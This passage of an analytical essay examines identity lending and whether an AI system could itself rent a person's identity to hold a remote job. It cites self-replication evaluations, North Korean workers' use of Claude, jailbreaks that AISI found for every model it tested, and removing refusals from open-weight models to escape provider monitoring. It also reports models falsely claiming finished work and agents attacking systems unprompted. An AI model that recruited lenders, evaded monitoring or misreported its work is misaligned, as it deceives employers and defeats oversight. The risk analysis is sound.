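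On its own, this wouldn't stop an operator from paying 500 people to attend and hand over their tokens. Merino and Ford cite Idena as evidence of the problem and add a step designed for elections. Each person takes the token into a private booth, where a machine prints one real credential and as many fake ones as the person wants. The order of printing determines which is real, and the voter sees that order but can't prove it to anyone afterwards. Both kinds appear to work, but the count mixes the ballots so that nobody can trace them, then discards those cast with fakes.

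A voter can then sell a fake credential, and the buyer won't find out. If credentials rent for r each and only a share q of them are real, the buyer pays r/q for each vote that counts. At a rent of $5, a real vote costs $25 if one credential in five is real, so a buyer who values a vote at $20 would stop buying. In a user study, 96% of participants understood how to use the fakes and 76% made at least one, but only 53% said they would make one in real life. The study can't show how many of them would cheat a buyer.

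Fake credentials can deter rental only if the renter can't tell whether the credential worked. That is possible in an election, where nobody needs to know whether a particular ballot counted. It wouldn't work for a bank account or a job, because the renter would find out at once whether the credential was accepted. Nor would it stop a woman from giving her real credential to a brother she wants to help.

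### Lending to an AI agent

In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an AI agent. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, wrote that a company founded to protect people from bots was now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity". World, quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, argues that many agents do useful work and that websites need a way to tell how many people are behind them. It cites Moltbook, where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote particular tokens.

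Exa's *World AgentKit* explains how the search service uses the system. An agent's owner first registers the agent's wallet, a cryptographic key the agent can sign with, in a public registry called AgentBook, and approves the registration in World's app. When the agent asks for a free search, Exa sends it a message to sign. Exa checks the signature, looks up the anonymous number of the person who registered the wallet, and checks that this person has free searches left. Each person gets 100 a month across all their agents. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, uses the same registry and requires the wallet holder to have visited an Orb.

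Making all of a person's agents share a single allowance works well against one person who runs a thousand agents, but not against one who pays a thousand others to register an agent each.

Suppose Anna registers an agent that looks up articles for her own research, while Ben registers a stranger's agent in return for $5. Exa receives a valid signature from each agent and finds a real, unique person behind it. In most cases of identity lending, automation or an unexpected location might expose Ben. Neither is suspicious here, because Exa expects software, which usually runs in a data centre far from its owner. Exa also can't check whether the searches match Ben's work or interests, because it has only an anonymous number for him.

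Anna is delegating and Ben is lending, but AgentKit identifies both of their agents to the service as software, so the only difference is whose instructions each agent follows. The evidence of whose instructions they are is in private messages and payments that the service never sees. World might find some large renters through patterns in the registry, as Idena's researchers did with transfers, but it probably wouldn't find one man who did a favour for a friend.

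Registering an agent takes one approval, so lending is also less work than it was on Idena, where participants had to return every one to three weeks. If Ben has never used Exa, he loses nothing when the stranger uses up his free searches.

#### Does an accountable person remain?

Supporters reply that a real person is still behind the agent's decisions and can face consequences. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce* reports that the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, which develops World's technology, compared AgentKit to a power of attorney. Websites can still block anyone they think is acting in bad faith.

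Blocking is more effective in a proof-of-personhood system that scans irises than on an ordinary platform, because a blocked person can't register again with new irises. Someone who loses an account on X can buy a phone code for about ten cents and open another. A renter who has a thousand identities blocked every month would need 12,000 different lenders in a year.

But being blocked is a mild form of accountability. Ben loses access to a service he may never have wanted, and the stranger moves on to another lender. The service doesn't know Ben's name, so it can't sue him or report him to the police without help from elsewhere. A power of attorney normally names both people, and the person who receives it has a duty to act for the one who gave it, whereas Ben's agent works for somebody else.

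*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter form of delegation, in which users limit what an agent may do and leave a record that others can audit. A related position paper, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, also proposes that agents identify themselves as AI. Such a record would help establish what Anna had authorised if her agent bought the wrong thing. It would also show that Ben had authorised the stranger's agent, which would help an investigator if the record could be traced to his name. But making it traceable would remove much of the anonymity that distinguishes a personhood credential from an ordinary identity check. It might not deter Ben either, since people have lent their real names to North Korean workers and gone to prison for it.

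#### Limiting what one credential unlocks

A service that can't identify lenders can still make their identities less valuable. Exa counts searches and page retrievals separately, so each person gets up to 200 free requests a month. If a request is worth one cent, the allowance is worth $2. An operator who rented 1,000 identities for $0.50 each per month would spend $500 and get $2,000 worth of requests. Cutting the total allowance to 40 requests would reduce that value to $400, less than the rent, but it would also limit people who use their own identities to 40 requests.

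Small limits suit free samples, where an honest user who runs out can pay for more, but they are much less useful for jobs. At least 13 employers paid a total of more than $970,000 for work done under Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong's identity, an average of up to about $75,000 each. A rule of one job per person would have prevented most of that, but a single salary would still have been far more than a lender's usual share. Employers would also need to share information to enforce the rule, and personhood credentials are designed to stop them from linking the same person's applications.

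## Could an AI system take the renter's place?

A renter does almost everything on a computer, so software could in principle do it too. In the known schemes, people use AI for parts of the job, such as writing code or answering interview questions. An AI system would take the renter's place only if it ran the whole arrangement, from finding the lender to receiving the money. Somebody could set it up to do that, or it could start doing so on its own while pursuing another goal.

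To hold a programming job under a lent identity, a renter has to find a lender, agree on terms, pass the identity checks and interviews, do the work, attend meetings, collect the pay and keep the lender cooperating. Researchers have tested AI on several of these steps, but rarely under the conditions a renter would face.

### Forging an identity and borrowing one

The test closest to the identity checks comes from *RepliBench* (2025), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. *RepliBench* measured the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without help. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep access to them.

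AISI built 20 evaluations of these skills in a closed environment, simulating outside services where possible, and tested seven models on them. It reports 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. In 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, it met that standard in nine. A model can meet the standard by succeeding in only about 7% of independent attempts, but an applicant who fails an employer's check rarely gets nine more tries.

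One task was to pass a simple KYC check by producing a picture of a made-up identity document and a selfie of the same invented person. Every model failed, often because it drew a crude card out of shapes and text. AISI concluded that models would struggle to get into the traditional financial system "without human enablers". It also expected later models to do much better at this task, because image generators had improved since the tests.

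A willing lender is such an enabler and makes forgery unnecessary, so the models' failure in 2025 would not have stopped an AI system that had one. If models can now forge convincing documents, they have less need of lenders at services with weak checks, but forgery doesn't help much with an American employer, which compares the applicant's details with official records.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. An AI renter hardly needs those last two skills, since it can work from wherever it already runs.

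The 60% is an average, so it doesn't show whether models can now pass the identity check, and the tasks are simpler than the real actions they represent. AISI says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. By the same reasoning, a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could rent someone's account, or that it would try.

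### AI in the existing schemes

Real employment fraud provides better evidence about interviews and daily work. In the 2025 undercover operation, Eldritch and García found that Aaron's team used AI tools to fill in job applications and generate answers to interview questions, but Aaron did the bargaining himself.

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, described North Korean workers who relied on AI much more heavily. They used Claude to invent work histories, tailor résumés, get through coding tests, write code and reply to colleagues. Building web interfaces made up 61% of their use, other programming 29% and interview preparation 10%. About 80% of the use appeared to be work for a current employer. In Anthropic's reconstructed examples, a worker asks how to use Outlook and what a colleague's smiley means.

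Anthropic concluded that these workers couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. This may overstate their dependence, because the company saw only the questions they asked, and people don't ask for help with what they can already do. But if Claude did most of the technical work, the worker mainly carried messages between the employer and the model. The models available in December 2026 are much stronger than the ones those workers used.

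Later reports are consistent with this. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that North Korean groups running remote-worker schemes were routinely using AI, according to the National Law Review's *North Korean Threat Groups Using AI in Remote Technical Employee Schemes* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. In one, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

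People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Copying tokens also doesn't require talking to a manager, as holding a remote job does. But the agents kept a long chain of actions going for more than a day with little direction, using models less capable than Anthropic's best, and that ability carries over to renting.

The renter may not have to do the job, since some North Korean workers subcontract it. The FBI says they pay freelancers a fraction of the salary, and also pay people to attend interviews and to send out as many applications as possible by hand. The worker still has to find people, pass on instructions, check results and move money. An AI system that couldn't complete a project could also subcontract it, provided that it could pay the freelancer and tell good work from bad.

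### Doing the paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how much freelance work AI can do without help. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real projects from 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. That is an average of 25 hours and about $580 each. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

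The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%, the figure the center first published in July 2026. The next best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 8.3% and 6.3%.

Stronger models have come out since. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests several of them on 122 professional tasks, and the best, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9%. The two scores aren't comparable, because Snorkel's tasks have outcomes a grader can verify, whereas the index measures whether a paying client would accept the result.

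The 15.8% figure is probably too pessimistic for a programming job. The index includes architecture, animation and music, and the center notes that current models finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. Longer projects weren't harder for the AI either. Salaried programmers also get more chances than freelancers, since a manager who dislikes their code usually sends it back with comments. The workers who depended on Claude in 2025 kept their jobs with much weaker models.

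In another respect, the score overstates what AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. An employee also has to work out which of two conflicting requests matters more, or remember why the team rejected an earlier idea.

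AI is also a poor judge of finished work. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator that hid a crude 3D model. When the center tried using an AI judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. A renter with the same standards would pay freelancers for bad work and send it to the employer. Checking by AI is still better than no checking, since the center got better results when a second AI criticised each draft.

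### The face on the screen

The obvious way for software to attend a meeting is to imitate a face. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) shows how little it can take to convince people. The hackers use an acquaintance's hijacked account to invite the target to a video call on a fake meeting site, where they play a secretly recorded webcam video of that acquaintance. They claim the sound isn't working and type instructions that install malware on the target's computer. The FBI says they stole more than $400 million in 18 months.

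Some of the newer videos are AI-generated fakes of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry, but the hackers still rely overwhelmingly on stolen recordings. According to the FBI, the fakes need only be good enough to pass as webcam video.

The hackers avoid having a conversation by claiming there is a sound problem. In a job interview, an AI would need a face and voice that could respond to unexpected questions for half an hour while everyone watched. The scheme is good evidence that people trust a moving face from a familiar account, but it isn't much evidence about whether AI could impersonate someone live in an interview.

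A lender who attends the interview herself removes the need for a fake, as she does with documents. An AI system could feed her answers during the interview, as the Bens did for Aidan Raney. Raney also knew enough about technology to sound convincing. A lender who stumbled over technical terms such as "Kubernetes" would be less useful, however good the answers were. If the lender won't appear on camera, the AI system has to impersonate her or pay a stand-in.

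### Has an AI system ever rented an identity?

A brief search found no confirmed case of an AI system renting someone's identity on its own initiative. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the service sees a real person's account and the lender may never learn that the messages come from an AI.

The closest evidence comes from a marketplace, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026) collected the 303 adverts that were public on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them through the site's programming interfaces. One account posted 20 adverts, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, but a person could have written the program and decided what to request.

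Four adverts sought someone to stand in for another professional. One wanted a native English speaker to represent a profile in interviews and daily communications for $60 an hour, or about $1,800 in all. A related advert attracted 72 applications. The person hired would lend their face and voice, much as the recruiter on GitHub first proposed. The study is inconsistent on whether all four adverts came through the ordinary website or software posted some of them.

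Another advert, closer to account rental, offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account at a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar attribute such adverts to human fraudsters who had automated their recruiting. Five more adverts, all posted by software, paid about $3 to $5 for registering on cryptocurrency or financial platforms and completing a KYC check. The aim was apparently to collect referral bonuses, so the poster may never have wanted control of the accounts.

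The adverts show that people will apply for such work on a site that openly advertises AI employers, but not that many deals followed. The study reports that 0.8% of places were filled, although another of its counts implies 2.4%.

Joe Wilkins, writing for the news site Futurism, thinks reported cases of AI hiring people look like publicity stunts. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* gives that view some support. It reports that an agent called Adi offered a Wired reporter $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which he found unpleasant.

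AI agents have taken other harmful actions that their developers did not expect. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. That makes it harder to dismiss the idea of an agent renting an identity unprompted, but renting requires someone's consent, unlike breaking into a computer.

### The eight steps compared

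The evidence is strongest for the technical work and weakest for dealing with the lender.

| Step | What AI has done | Setting | What still needs the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a lender | Possibly posted adverts for human helpers | Live marketplace; people may have been in charge (Mehta and Deshkumar) | Answering the offer |
| Agree terms | Persuaded simulated people to hand over money | Closed test (AISI) | Consenting, and trusting the promise of pay |
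| Pass the identity checks | Failed to forge a document and selfie in 2025 | Closed test (AISI) | Providing a genuine document and a matching face |
| Get through interviews | Helped people prepare and answer technical questions | Real job fraud (Anthropic) | Appearing on camera and speaking |
| Do the work | Matched professionals on 15.8% of freelance projects; wrote much of some workers' code | Test with human judges (Center for AI Safety); real jobs run by people (Anthropic) | Keeping the employer's laptop online; approving some logins |
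| Attend meetings | Produced fake video of known people; drafted messages to colleagues | Real thefts run by people (FBI); real jobs (Anthropic) | Appearing when the camera has to be on |
| Collect the pay | Handled cryptocurrency transactions | Closed test (AISI) | Receiving the salary and forwarding it |
| Keep the lender cooperating | Pestered a reporter who hesitated over a one-off errand | One real offer (The Decoder) | Staying willing, for months |

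The last column lists what recruiters already buy from people. A lender can provide any of it without knowing that the renter is software.

### How the odds combine

An AI system that is fairly good at every step can still fail overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 90% chance of completing each step and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. Its chance of completing all eight is

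0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

At 80% per step the result drops to 17%, and at 99% it rises to 92%.

If the system can retry any failed step once, its chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and its chance of completing the whole chain rises from 43% to 92%. But only some steps allow a retry. The system can approach another potential lender, offer different terms or apply to another employer. It can't easily repeat an identity check after somebody has noticed a lie, or persuade a manager who has just fired it to take it back. If only the first two steps and the interviews allow one retry, the chance of completing the chain is 0.99³ × 0.9⁵, or about 57%.

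Even that assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The same problem often ruins both attempts, as when a lender can't pronounce the answers. If retrying fixed only half of the failures at each step, each step would succeed 95% of the time and the whole chain 66% of the time.

Making many attempts can compensate for very low odds at a single step. John Kurrle's applications led to about one job offer for every eleven sent. At that rate, 22 applications would give an 88% chance of at least one offer. Software can fill in 22 applications at almost no cost, but the interviews that follow take up the lender's evenings.

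The later steps also repeat, since meetings, pay and the lender's goodwill all have to continue. If the arrangement has a 90% chance of surviving each month, again an invented figure, it has a 53% chance of lasting six months. But if the system collects a salary for every month the arrangement survives, it would receive an average of 4.2 months' pay over that period, so the arrangement could be profitable even if it is likely to collapse eventually.

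### What stands in the way

#### Start-up money

Someone who rents a courier account pays every week, but a lender who takes a share of a salary is paid when the employer pays. An AI system with almost no money could therefore offer a share of its salary to a lender who was willing to wait. It would still have to pay for its own computing. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If a day of programming also cost $50, which is a guess, the system would spend about $1,050 over the 21 working days before its first monthly paycheck.

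On Raney's terms, the renter would have received $56,000 a year. Computing at $50 a day for 250 days would cost $12,500, leaving $43,500 before tax.

In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier published a letter, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, that suggests how hard the first thousand dollars might be to earn. Its sender claimed to be an AI agent with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10, under rules that forbade it to forge documents or borrow its operator's identity. In 20 hours no identity check stopped it. It failed at earlier steps, because of tests meant to block bots, sites that treat new accounts as suspect and payment services that take days to release money. One task it could have completed in time offered a prize of $10.50 but required a stake of $13.27.

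Schneier accepted that a person might have written the letter, so it is weak evidence about AI agents. But the obstacles it describes are ordinary, and a lender would remove several of them. Her accounts are years old, and she can pass tests meant for humans. She wouldn't solve the shortage of money unless she were willing to invest in the scheme.

Many AI systems wouldn't face this problem, because the person who runs them already pays the bills. Others could use someone else's account with an AI company. In one case that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, hackers used a stolen key to such an account for about three weeks.

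#### Refusals and monitoring

A model may refuse to do the renter's work. In AISI's tests, some models skipped subtasks that seemed unethical, and some refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Others claimed to have finished without doing anything, which would be a serious problem if a model took the renter's place.

Someone who wanted an AI to act as the renter could try to override its refusals. AISI found ways to do this in every system it tested. It took ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both times are for requests about biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI found that most other requests were easier to get through. But a person has to apply these methods. They don't make a model more likely to look for a lender unprompted, which depends on the model's own inclinations.

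AI companies also monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic banned the North Korean accounts it found in 2025 and improved its detection. But it had learned of many of them from public reporting and shared intelligence, and a request to fix a web page looks the same whether an honest programmer or an impostor sends it.

If an AI system handled all eight steps, its provider would have a much better chance of noticing the scheme, because the same account would contain the search for a lender, the false career, the interview answers and the instructions for forwarding the salary. No employer or bank sees all of that, and neither does an AI company when a human renter uses its system only to write code.

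This advantage disappears if the model runs on the renter's own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, cheaply remove much of its tendency to refuse, and use it without a provider monitoring it. On Snorkel's test, Kimi 3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passes 43.4% of tasks, only 2.5 percentage points behind the leader. Running a model of that size still takes expensive hardware, which raises the question of cost again.

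#### Lenders who want to meet someone

A cautious lender may ask for a video call or a meeting before handing over her documents. The AI system could refuse and look for someone less careful, like Lexi, who accepted a laptop after weeks of online chat. It could also pay someone to appear on the call, as North Korean workers do for interviews.

Alternatively, the system could tell lenders that it is an AI. The marketplace adverts drew tens of thousands of applications, mostly for harmless tasks, from people who had signed up to work for AI agents. Some lenders might even prefer software to a stranger who could turn up at their door. Others would worry, with good reason, about who had set it up.

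#### A state programme and a lone system

North Korea's success doesn't show that a single AI system would succeed. The FBI calls it the only country that devotes state-level resources and nationwide technical talent to this kind of fraud. Its teams have managers, brokers, spare identities and ways to move money through China. When one worker loses a job, colleagues still have theirs, but an AI system with only one lender has to start over if it loses that lender.

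An AI system also needs only one lender, who can keep the employer's laptop at home, receive the salary and appear in meetings. With her help, the system needs no laptop farm, forged licence or chain of shell companies. A scheme this small would not leave the shared addresses and reused accounts that have helped investigators find larger ones.

The lender could keep all the money. Under Raney's terms and with an $80,000 salary, she would receive about $6,667 a month and keep $2,000. If she kept a full month's pay, she would gain an extra $4,667, but the renter would stop working and she would lose $2,000 in every later month. She would come out ahead only if she expected the job to last less than about two and a half more months. North Korean teams have sometimes used threats as well, while an AI system acting alone would rely mainly on the lender's wish to keep the income.

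That wish weakens as AI improves. A lender who realises that software is doing the job could subscribe to a similar model herself, pay the $12,500 a year for computing and keep the other $67,500. She would be deceiving her employer about how she worked, but she would no longer be lending her identity. She has reason to lend to an AI only while it does something she can't easily do with an ordinary subscription, such as winning the job, or while she doesn't know that the renter is an AI.
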